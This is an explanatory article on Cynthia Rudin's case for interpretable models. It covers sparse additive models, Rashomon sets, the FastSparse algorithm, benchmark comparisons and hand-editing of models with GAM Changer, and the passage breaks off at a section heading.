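# Cynthia Rudin's sparse additive models and the tools for editing and choosing interpretable models

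## Why Rudin wants experts to be able to correct a model

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds predictive models people can understand. Cynthia Rudin, who directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, works mostly on decisions where a mistake can do serious harm, such as whether to grant a loan, release a defendant on bail or treat a patient for seizures. For these decisions she opposes black box models, meaning models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owners keep the formula secret. She wants to replace them with interpretable models, which let a person see how each prediction is made without a separate explanation.

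Rudin gives two main reasons. First, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on tabular data, where each column holds a meaningful feature. Second, domain experts such as physicians, lenders or engineers can find mistakes in a model they can read and help fix them, even if they don't know machine learning. Researchers at Duke and elsewhere have since written software that makes these repairs easier.

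### Additive models, trees and the Rashomon set

A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the features, and $\beta_0$ is a starting score that everyone gets. Each $f_j$ is a shape function that turns one feature's value into a score, and the $\sum$ sign means adding up the scores of all $k$ features. A shape function can be a smooth curve, but GAMs usually cut a continuous feature into bins and give every value in a bin the same score, so the function looks like a staircase. The left-hand side is the log odds. Undoing the logarithm turns a total score $s$ into a probability: $p = e^s/(1+e^s)$.

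Suppose a lender uses a GAM with three features to predict whether an applicant will default. Every applicant starts at −1.2, and one receives the following scores.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Bin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | 70% | 60% to 80% | +0.9 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 4 | 3 or more | +0.6 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 years | 15 years or more | −0.8 |

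The total is −0.5, which means a 38% risk of default. If the applicant had made no inquiries, and that bin had a score of −0.3, the total would be −1.4 and the risk about 20%. A loan officer can check the whole calculation by hand, and she can dispute a single line of it. Wang, Kale and colleagues point out in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) that anyone can change one shape function without changing the others, because the model only adds them together.

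A training algorithm chooses the scores that make the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits past cases, as small as it can. A common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is 1 for people who defaulted and −1 for people who repaid. The applicant above adds 0.47 to the loss if she repaid and 0.97 if she defaulted. The second number is larger because the model had put her probability of default below 50%.

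A sparse model uses few features, steps or branches. The loss itself doesn't keep a model small, so researchers usually add a penalty for size. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a penalty of 0.01, which lets a model add a term only if that term cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. But Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that people resist very simple descriptions of complicated matters. They suggest that a lender might prefer several small models, one for each aspect of a credit history, combined at the end.

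A decision tree makes its prediction with a series of yes-or-no questions instead of adding up scores. In an example from *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), based on data on criminal reoffending, a tree predicts that a defendant with no juvenile crimes and more than three prior crimes will commit a new offence within two years. Each answer determines the next question, so a tree can capture combinations of features that a plain GAM, with one score per feature, leaves out.

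For many datasets, no single model fits clearly better than all the others. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 Japanese film that presents four views of the same murder. The Rashomon set is all the models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best model's loss. With a margin of 5%, Wang and colleagues found 1,365 decision trees in the Rashomon set for the reoffending data.

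Equally accurate models can still differ a great deal. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared several on loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 and a two-layer additive model 0.81, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. The researchers then scrambled one feature, the share of revolving credit in use. The loss of the logistic regression rose by 23%, while that of the additive model did not change. A lender who doubted that feature could therefore have used the additive model instead.

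### The New York power grid

Rudin traces her interest in readable models to a project with Con Edison, the company that runs New York City's electricity network. Scientists at Columbia and MIT wanted to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, so the company could inspect the riskiest ones first. Some of the cable records dated back to the 1880s. The most complete record of past failures was a set of more than 150,000 trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, who wrote "service box" in more than 38 different ways.

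In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalls that she began with a black box method and "it was a disaster". She was recommending repairs that made no sense. She switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who helped her find faults in the models and the data. After that, she says, accuracy rose well above what the black boxes had achieved.

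Rudin was more specific in earlier accounts about where the gain came from. She wrote in 2018 that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, and that the significant improvements came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. Steve Ierome, the most experienced Con Edison engineer on the project when it started, believed that serious failures follow earlier trouble at the same spot. To test this, the Columbia researchers had to rely on the tickets, which they did not trust and at first could not read. Ierome was right, and past trouble became one of the most important features in the ranking.

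The engineers mostly corrected the data. Rudin and colleagues report that expert review led to improvements "generally to the sources of data and initial data processing". Not every part of the system was small, since the team sorted the tickets using a support vector machine, a standard classification method, with thousands of variables. Engineers checked the results using a "report card" that listed each manhole's past events, inspections and cables. In a blind test in the Bronx, the top tenth of the ranked list captured 44% of the serious events of 2009. That is a respectable result from such messy records, but the test didn't include a rival system built without the engineers, so we can't tell how much they contributed to it.

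### From one model to many

The project led Rudin into interpretable machine learning, and in her 2018 paper she drew on it to argue against explaining black boxes. The explanations she criticizes are second models that imitate the black box. She argues that such a model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, it could replace it. An expert who sees something odd then has to troubleshoot both models.

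That still leaves open what should happen when an expert can read the model but does not like it. Rudin and colleagues addressed this question in 2024, and their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A model that people can read has flaws that people can read. A black box has flaws too, but they stay hidden.
2. Domain experts notice the flaws. In the authors' experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they see things in it to fix.
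3. Fixing the flaws makes the model better in use. Real data are messy, and what a physician or lender knows can make up for records that are missing or misleading.
4. Standard training algorithms get in the way, because they return one model. Someone who wants a change has to turn it into a new optimization problem and run the algorithm again, and the next objection starts the process over. Rudin calls this difficulty the interaction bottleneck.
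5. Algorithms should therefore find the whole Rashomon set and let experts search it. Every model in the set is about as accurate as the best one, so an expert can choose on other grounds and lose very little.

The claim that repairs make a model better is the one I would expect a sceptic to press.

Wang and colleagues retell a well-known case in the GAM Changer paper, in which models of pneumonia gave asthma a score that lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because asthmatic patients had received care sooner. The pattern in the records was real, so a model corrected to remove it would fit those records worse and do worse on a test with similar records. The corrected model could fall outside the Rashomon set, since membership depends on the loss on the same data. A physician who searched the set would then find no suitable model and would have to change the score by hand. Choosing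 a model and editing one are different remedies, although Rudin and colleagues present GAM Changer, an editor, as a way of exploring the Rashomon set.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In *Many Good Models Leads To…*, her slides for a 2025 machine learning conference, Rudin describes the bottleneck: "ML algorithms only return one model. No human interaction." In April 2026 she gave a keynote at a conference of INFORMS, the American operations research society. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she called returning only one model a fundamental flaw in the framework and proposed that algorithms return every sufficiently good model for users to compare and filter.

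Rudin is less consistent about how far the problem is solved. In the 2025 slides, she writes "No More Interaction Bottleneck" beside the tools for decision trees. In the abstract of her Wharton talk, *Simpler Machine Learning Models for a Complicated World*, she writes only that those tools "mitigate" the bottleneck. The milder word seems right, since she mentions in the August 2026 interview with AIhub that some of her students are still working on feasible ways to compute Rashomon sets.

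In the same interview, she accepts that black boxes are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising or labelling pictures of dogs. They are also fine where a person can correct the output, as when a black box outlines the organs in a medical scan and a human fixes the lines. She says researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they do not know what interpretability means for such models. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) reports her view, from an earlier lecture, that neural networks were then the only technique that worked on raw data, while all methods performed similarly on tabular data. Her case for correction by experts therefore applies mainly to tabular data and to noisy outcomes such as loan defaults, rearrests and illness.

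### Who made the tools

Rudin co-wrote most of the software she recommends. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) introduced FastSparse, which fits sparse GAMs quickly. Rudin wrote the paper with Jiachang Liu and Chudi Zhong, also of Duke, and Margo Seltzer of the University of British Columbia. Later that year, Rui Xin, Zhong, Zhi Chen, Takuya Takagi, Seltzer and Rudin published *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, which introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every tree in the Rashomon set. TimberTrek, a visual browser for those trees, came out in September 2022. Its first author is Zijie Wang of Georgia Tech, and Rudin is one of his seven co-authors.

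Rudin recommends GAM Changer, a tool that lets a user edit a fitted GAM on screen, though she is not one of its authors. Wang built it with Duen Horng Chau, also of Georgia Tech; Alex Kale of the University of Washington; Harsha Nori, Mihaela Vorvoreanu, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research; and Peter Stella and Mark Nunnally of NYU Langone Health. An early version appeared in *GAM Changer* (2021), and the full paper followed in August 2022. In 2024 Rudin and colleagues advised anyone who finds a flaw in a first interpretable model to try either TreeFARMS with TimberTrek, or GAM Changer with a 2023 algorithm that finds many good sparse GAMs. Her 2025 slides pair GAM Changer with FastSparse.

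## Fitting a sparse additive model with FastSparse

A lender can read a GAM with 19 steps in a few minutes, but finding the right 19 steps is hard even for a computer. Liu and colleagues designed FastSparse to find an approximate solution on a large dataset in under a minute, even when many features carry nearly the same information.

### From curves to yes-or-no questions

FastSparse first replaces each continuous feature $x$ with many yes-or-no questions of the form "is $x$ at least $\theta$?", one for every value $\theta$ that occurs in the data. In the example from Rudin's slides for a 2022 talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning @ Duke*, the questions are whether a person's age is at least 16, at least 17, and so on up to 90. Each question has a weight, and a person's score for age is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes. Plotted against age, the score is a staircase with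 a step wherever a question has a nonzero weight.

The credit model that Liu and colleagues published uses "at most" conditions instead of "at least", which gives the same step functions. One of its features is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, where higher is better. Four conditions on this estimate have nonzero weights: at most 63 (+0.18), at most 70 (+0.14), at most 74 (+0.23) and at most 83 (+0.26). An applicant with an estimate of 60 meets all four, which adds 0.81 towards a prediction of default. An estimate of 72 adds 0.49, and an estimate above 83 adds nothing.

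FastSparse looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i w^T x_i}\right) + \lambda_0 \|w\|_0 + \lambda_2 \|w\|_2^2$$

The first term is the logistic loss, summed over all $n$ people. In the second term, $\|w\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, which is the total number of steps in all the staircases, and $\lambda_0$ is the penalty for each step, which was 5 in the credit model. The last term is a small penalty on the squares of the weights, used mainly to speed up the search.

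Counting steps makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. There are more than $10^{45}$ ways to choose 19 questions from the 1,917 that the credit data produce. The popular workaround is LASSO, which replaces the count with an $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That version is easy to solve, but it penalizes the size of a weight as well as its presence. It penalizes a weight of 2 twenty times as much as a weight of 0.1, so it shrinks the weights that ought to be large. Liu and colleagues rejected LASSO for this reason.

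Exact solvers keep the count and can prove their answer is the best. But they may take days or run out of memory on a problem of modest size, and they perform poorly when features are highly correlated. Staircase questions are about as correlated as features can be, since "at least 40" and "at least 41" have the same answer for almost everyone.

### The search

FastSparse gives up the proof. It starts from a reasonable set of questions and improves the set one swap at a time.

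1. Take one question out of the model. If the loss does not rise, leave it out.
2. Otherwise, rank the questions outside the model by how steeply the loss would fall if each one received a small weight, and try them in that order.
3. For each candidate, take a deliberately long step, so as to land beyond its best weight.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the loss that the candidate could achieve. If the bound is no better than the best loss so far, discard the candidate.
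5. If the candidate survives, find its best weight approximately. If the loss improves, make the swap, refit all the weights and start again.
6. If no candidate works, put the original question back and record a failure.

The long step corrects a weakness in earlier methods, which replace the loss curve with a parabola that lies above it and jump to the parabola's lowest point. This jump never increases the loss, but Liu and colleagues prove that it also never passes the true minimum, so the earlier methods may need many small moves to get close. FastSparse jumps twice as far, or three times as far if that is still too short. Once it has a point on each side of the minimum, it can calculate a much tighter bound.

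Even one point gives a bound, thanks to the charge on squared weights. That charge forces the loss curve $f$ to bend upwards at least as fast as the parabola $\lambda_2 x^2$. If the curve has slope $\alpha_1$ at the point $x_1$, then moving the weight by any amount $h$ gives

$$f(x_1+h) \ge f(x_1) + h\alpha_1 + h^2\lambda_2$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $h = -\alpha_1/(2\lambda_2)$, where it equals $f(x_1) - \alpha_1^2/(4\lambda_2)$. Suppose the loss is 100, the slope is 0.2 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.001. The bound is then $100 - 0.04/0.004 = 90$. If the best loss so far is 88, FastSparse can drop the candidate without working out its best weight. The penalty per step doesn't affect this comparison, because a swap leaves the number of steps unchanged. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 0.01 would raise the bound to 99 and rule out far more candidates. When $\lambda_2$ is zero, FastSparse uses tangent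 lines instead of parabolas, which give a weaker bound.

The order in which FastSparse tries to remove questions also matters. Earlier software went down the list in a fixed order and returned to the top after every successful swap, so it kept retesting questions it had already failed to replace. FastSparse counts the failed attempts to replace each question and starts with the questions that have the fewest. It stops when no single swap improves the model, so it can miss a better model that would require two changes at once.

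### The exponential version

Liu and colleagues also offer a version with the exponential loss, $e^{-ys}$, where $s$ is the person's total score. With this loss, the best weight for a yes-or-no question has an exact formula, so the algorithm needs no parabolas or bounds. The formula comes from AdaBoost, a 1997 method that combines many weak rules into a strong one.

Give each person an importance equal to their current loss, so that badly predicted people count for more. Let $d$ be the share of the total importance that belongs to people for whom the question points the wrong way. The best weight is then $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-d}{d}$, and adding the question changes the total loss from $H$ to $2H\sqrt{d(1-d)}$. The question is worth its price only if this saves more than $\lambda_0$. After some algebra, the condition is that $d$ lies outside the interval

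$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \frac{1}{2H}\sqrt{\lambda_0(2H-\lambda_0)}$$

With a loss of 100 and $\lambda_0 = 5$, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.66. A question with a weighted error of 0.3 would reduce the loss by 8.3, to 91.7, so it enters the model with a weight of 0.42. A question with an error of 0.4 would reduce the loss by only 2.0, so it is left out. An error above 0.66 is as useful as one below 0.34, since a negative weight reverses the question.

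Liu and colleagues see no clear disadvantage in the exponential loss, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the logistic loss. If a model gave a 1% chance to a person's actual outcome, that person adds 4.6 to the logistic loss and about 10 to the exponential loss. At 0.1%, the figures are 6.9 and 31.6. A few wrongly recorded outcomes could therefore distort a model more if it is fitted with the exponential loss. This did not show in the credit data, where the two versions had similar AUCs.

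### The 2022 experiments

The main test used the FICO credit data, with 10,459 people and 1,917 yes-or-no features. FastSparse kept 19 of them, drawn from 11 of the original features, and took 3.15 seconds with the exponential loss. A comparable model with the logistic loss took 5.95 seconds.

The published weights also contain a small flaw that anyone can see. For "months since the most recent credit inquiry", the model has a step at 0 and another at −8. An applicant with an inquiry this month gets +0.36, while one whose record shows −8 gets −0.41. The number of months since an inquiry can't be negative, so −8 must be a code, but the model treats it as a quantity. Liu and colleagues mention that they did not create separate features for missing values.

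The exponential version of FastSparse was generally about four times faster than its closest rival, L0Learn, an earlier package for the same problem. Since FastSparse reuses L0Learn's code for basic calculations, the gain comes from the search and not from better programming. The models were equally good, with accuracy curves that largely overlap on the credit data and two reoffending datasets. LASSO did worse on the reoffending data at the same number of steps, and also on artificial data with 1,000 correlated features, where it was less successful at finding the 25 that mattered.

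Later work on sparse linear models has mostly tried to supply the missing proof of optimality. The usual method is branch and bound, which divides all possible models into groups, calculates a lower bound on the loss in each group, and discards the groups that cannot contain the best model. FastSparse applies the same reasoning to one candidate at a time. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) gives a faster way to calculate the bounds. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) adapts that work to graphics chips and speeds up the calculation by orders of magnitude. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) describes a method that processes many groups at once on a single chip and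 beats commercial solvers, though for numerical outcomes and not yes-or-no ones.

With a proof of this kind, a lender would know that no better model of the same size exists for her data. The proof would not make the model more accurate on new applicants, and FastSparse may often have found the best model already.

### Do small additive models match black boxes?

Rudin wrote in her 2022 slides that, even on challenging benchmarks, "interpretable models' accuracy = black box accuracy". The main evidence is again the FICO data. Rudin and colleagues reported these results in 2024.

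| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.757 | 69.7% |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 72.3% |
| FastSparse | 0.791 | 72.4% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.792 | 72.2% |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 0.799 | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 73.8% |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and boosted trees are a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Results varied by about 0.02 from one part of the data to another, which is more than most of the gaps in the table. FastSparse therefore matches the black boxes here.

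Rudin and colleagues consider this a demanding test, because the organizers of the 2018 competition that used these data thought no accurate and interpretable model existed. But simple models can do as well as complex ones even on data that are hard to predict. Here plain logistic regression beat both the boosted trees and the neural network, which suggests that the data contain few complicated patterns that would favor a black box. The outcome is whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the rate is 50% in the standard version only because of how the data were sampled, so a lender with an ordinary portfolio would have to lower the model's starting score before using its probabilities.

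Rudin and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect ties, from 2023 work led by co-author Lesia Semenova. The argument starts from noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes.

1. Noise in the outcomes makes the loss vary more from one sample to the next.
2. The loss on the training data then becomes a poor guide to the loss on new data, and a complicated model easily fits the noise.
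3. An analyst who notices this, usually by testing on data held back from training, switches to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction come close to the best loss. With so many good models, some of them are likely to be simpler still.

They expect this to hold for reoffending, loan defaults and many medical outcomes. They say it can fail when a complicated rule determines the outcome with no noise, because there may then be very few good models and no simple ones.

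The third step is the weakest. Switching to a simpler kind of model can reduce overfitting, but a random forest also reduces it by averaging many trees, while remaining complicated. The argument also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many borrowers, the loss varies less between samples, and a black box can pick up patterns that were too faint before. So noise makes a tie more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

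### Independent benchmarks

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, comparing 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. It did not include FastSparse, but it did include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that is not designed to be sparse and may also include scores for pairs of features. An EBM should therefore be at least as accurate as a FastSparse model on most data. The table shows some of the results after tuning, next to those for a linear model and LightGBM, a leading version of boosted trees.

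| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | AUC (higher is better) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Maternal health risk | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.461 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Typical error (lower is better) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 |
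| Miami house prices | Typical error | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 |

The additive model ties with the black box on the credit and diabetes data. On the aerofoil data, which come from physics and contain little noise, its error is a third larger than the black box's. Both results fit the argument from noise. The coupon data fit it less well, because whether a driver accepts a coupon is surely noisy, yet the additive model is still worse by 0.04. Presumably the driver's decision depends on combinations of features, such as the type of coupon together with the time of day. The maternal health data suggest that not every medical problem suits a GAM.

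TabArena also gives some reason to doubt the 2024 baselines. On the FICO data, its random forest scored 0.793 and its LightGBM 0.799, while Rudin and colleagues reported 0.757 for their random forest and 0.789 for their boosted trees. The two teams split the data differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But better tuning may explain part of the difference, in which case FastSparse, at 0.791, would be slightly behind the best black boxes instead of level with them.

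Erickson and colleagues rank the models over all 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. When each model was tuned and several versions of it were combined, LightGBM scored 1,532 and the EBM 1,292. With that 240-point gap, LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five. With default settings, the two were nearly equal, at 1,206 and 1,202, so an analyst who does no tuning loses very little on average by choosing the EBM.

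The best black boxes have improved since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that train once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and then make predictions for a new table without further training. According to the Neuralk-AI Research Team's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), they now lead TabArena, ahead of tuned tree ensembles. *TabAbax* (2026) gives one of them, TabPFN-3.5, a rating of 1,859, against 1,411 for tuned and combined LightGBM. Ratings have shifted as new models joined, so these can't be compared directly with the 2025 ratings, but boosted trees now trail the leader by more than the EBM trailed boosted trees.

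Elo counts wins but ignores their size, which matters a great deal for noisy data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 of its loan default datasets. But logistic regression is a linear model, and on the credit card data in TabArena, the EBM's step functions closed nearly all of the 0.04 gap between the linear model and LightGBM. On the FICO data, an earlier version of TabPFN scored 0.801 to the EBM's 0.799, a difference too small for most lenders to care about.

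Other recent work finds a larger loss of accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM with smooth curves reached 0.900, a difference the paper considers a real loss. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that GAMs do worse when many features act in combination but are otherwise competitive on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models are also strongest on small datasets, so that advantage may not last. There is still little direct evidence, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable models on 216 datasets, describes earlier guidance on their relative performance as limited.

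Rudin's claim therefore holds best for noisy yes-or-no outcomes where each feature contributes roughly independently, as in much of consumer credit. It fails for physical measurements and prices, and it can fail for human behaviour when combinations of features matter. An analyst can find out which case applies by fitting a black box first and then trying to match it with an interpretable model, starting with FastSparse, as Rudin and colleagues advise. If the additive model doesn't match the black box, they suggest adding scores for pairs of features. In 2026 the black box should be a tabular foundation model, since a tie with boosted trees no longer shows that the interpretable model is as good as any other.

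## Editing a fitted model by hand with GAM Changer

An analyst who spots the meaningless step at −8 in the FastSparse credit model can set the score for that code to zero without retraining the model or changing the rest of it. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer so people could make such changes on screen. Before that, an editor had to write code and adjust individual scores until the model behaved as expected, which most physicians couldn't do.

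### How an edit works

The user loads a trained GAM and a set of validation samples, which are past cases with known outcomes. GAM Changer plots one shape function at a time, starting with the feature that contributes most to the predictions. In a medical model, a score of zero means average risk and a positive score means higher risk than average. The user draws a box around part of the curve and chooses what to do with the bins inside it:

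- Interpolate: replace the scores with a straight line from the first selected bin to the last.
- Align: give all the bins the score of the one at the left or right edge, or their average.
- Make monotone: change the scores as little as possible so that they only rise, or only fall.
- Delete: set the scores to zero.
- Move: drag the bins up or down.

The monotone tool uses isotonic regression. If bin $b$ has the score $f_b$ and contains $n_b$ people, the tool looks for new scores $g_b$ that minimize

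$$\sum_b n_b\,(g_b - f_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \dots$$

Suppose four neighboring bins have scores of 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3 and contain 40, 30, 10 and 20 patients. The middle two are out of order, so both become 1.15, their average weighted by number of patients, and the outer two stay the same. Interpolation would give 0.9, 1.03, 1.17 and 1.3, regardless of how many patients were in each bin.

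After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the accuracy, the AUC and the number of each kind of mistake. The user can see these figures for all the samples, those in the selected region, or a subgroup such as women. Another panel compares the people in the selected region with everyone in the training data and ranks the features by how much the two groups differ. For example, someone editing the score for very old patients would see that an unusually large share of them are women.

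The program saves every edit as a separate version, with the time and a note where the user can record the reason. Users can undo any edit, and they must review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

### A sepsis model for children

Two physicians on the research team tried the tool on medical models. One of them had trained a GAM on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used seven measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, and 83 keywords from the description of the child's complaint. Its AUC was 0.865. The data recorded whether a child received treatment, so the model learned to predict what doctors did, which isn't always what the child needed.

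The physician shared a screen with three researchers and began with temperature. Predicted risk rose at both ends of the curve, as expected, because sepsis can cause either a fever or an abnormally low temperature. But the curve also peaked near 96°F, and the team knew of no physiological reason why 96°F would be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician interpolated the scores from 95 to 96.5°F to remove the peak. The curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician leveled this dip so that nobody would think these children were healthier than they were, then used the monotone tool on several smaller dips between 104 and 105.5°F.

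At breathing rates above the normal range, the predicted risk went up and down, and either interpolation or the monotone tool would have fixed that. But the curve also had a plateau at the rates seen in many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast without having sepsis. Interpolating with a straight line would have erased the plateau, so the physician chose the monotone tool.

The model represented blood pressure as the difference from the normal value for the child's age. Predicted risk was highest at about 15 points below normal and fell at lower pressures, which made a child with dangerously low pressure look safer. Only 19 of the 5,000 sample patients were more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk score to 0.38 for every reading more than 15 points below normal. This may cause false alarms when a reading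 is wrong, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis.

The team applied this preference unevenly. It kept an unexplained jump in risk at very high blood pressure because extra alarms were safer, but it removed the unexplained peak at 96°F, even though doing so lowers the predicted risk for those children. Someone with the same values could have kept both. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues would prioritize lowering the predicted risk. In 2022 they planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there.

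### Pneumonia patients over 100

The second model predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. It was built from 46 features in the records of 14,199 patients and had an AUC of 0.853. This time a machine learning researcher made the edits while discussing them with a physician and two colleagues.

The score for age climbs from −0.4 for patients in their 20s to 0.5 for those in their 90s. After 100 it drops to the level of people about 30 years younger. *GAM Changer* reports the same drop in a random forest and in XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, where it is harder to detect. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, who studied the same data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), thought the drop was probably not real, although people who live that long might have genes that help them recover. The 2015 study had very few patients over 95, and the error bars were wide enough for the risk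 to be flat from age 90 onwards. The GAM Changer team gave the oldest patients the same score as those slightly younger.

Accuracy on the 5,000 samples fell by 0.0004, or two patients. Both were among the 28 patients the edit affected, and both had survived, though the edited model predicted death. An editor who watched only the overall accuracy would hardly notice an edit that produced a new mistake for one in 14 of the patients it affected. Wang and colleagues accept that overall measures barely change after edits to a few bins, which is why the tool can report on the selected region alone.

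But 28 patients are too few to show whether the edit was right, and the whole dataset would supply only about 80. The samples also came from the training data. *GAM Changer* argues that almost any change to a fitted model makes it worse on its training data, and that this edit probably makes it better on new patients. That is plausible, but checking it would take many more patients of this age.

Both cases used explainable boosting machines, not FastSparse models. The boosting machines had up to 256 bins per feature and ten scores for pairs of features. Curves that detailed can have many odd bumps and dips. A FastSparse curve with four steps can have far fewer, though it can still contain a mistake like the one at −8.

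### Asthma and the causal objection

The best-known edit is to the asthma score. Researchers first found the asthma pattern in a large mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a more readable, rule-based method had learned the asthma pattern, and the researchers were sure that the neural network had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to intensive care, where asthmatic patients usually went at once. The researchers knew ways to remove it from the neural network, but they rejected the network because it might contain similar patterns that they couldn't see.

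In the GAM, asthma has a score of −0.2, which would lower an 11% risk of death to 9.2%. Wang and colleagues deleted the score, so that asthma no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk. They call this a conservative edit, since the right score might be positive, and say that finding out would take further experiments.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that such a patch misses the real problem. The records show how likely patients are to survive with the usual hospital care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know how likely that person is to survive without it. The asthma score was correct for predicting survival with hospital care, and changing it does not make the rest of the model predict survival at home.

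This is a serious difficulty for hand editing because editors fix what looks odd. Asthma stood out because its score had the wrong sign. If good care had halved the apparent danger of some other illness, its score would still be positive and a physician would have little reason to question it. Asthma was also not the only illness whose score had a surprising sign. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds heart disease and an obstructed airway.

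van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, recommend "predictions under interventions" instead. The modeler first states which decision the model will support, then estimates the patient's risk under each option. This takes either a randomized trial or causal inference, a set of methods that try to correct for the reasons why some patients received a treatment and others did not.

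They also give an example of how an ordinary score can mislead. A New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease estimates a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. If she enters the same details without the medication, the estimate falls to 8%, but she would be wrong to stop taking it. The estimate is probably higher with the medication because people taking it had a history of high blood pressure, which the model left out.

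Caruana agrees that whether a model is right depends on its use. He considers the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. The dispute is over how to repair it. Causal methods need data on both options, and if nearly every asthmatic patient went to hospital, these records can't be used to learn what happens to those who stay at home. A trial that withheld care from them would be unethical. A physician's judgment may then be the best guide available, and a score of zero is at least safer than −0.2. If the records do include similar patients whom doctors treated differently, a causal estimate is better than a curve redrawn by hand.

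### Why suspect features should stay in during training

Caruana advises against trying to avoid this problem by removing asthma from the data before training. He wants analysts to keep every suspect feature, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and only then delete or edit.

Keeping the asthma column during training helps because the pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are correlated with asthma. Without the column, the training algorithm could shift some of asthma's negative score onto those features, and an editor would have to find it in several places. With the column, most of the effect should collect there, and the editor can remove it with a single deletion. Correlated features can still share an effect when all of them are in the model, so an editor who deletes one should also check the curves of the others.

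### The study of seven data scientists

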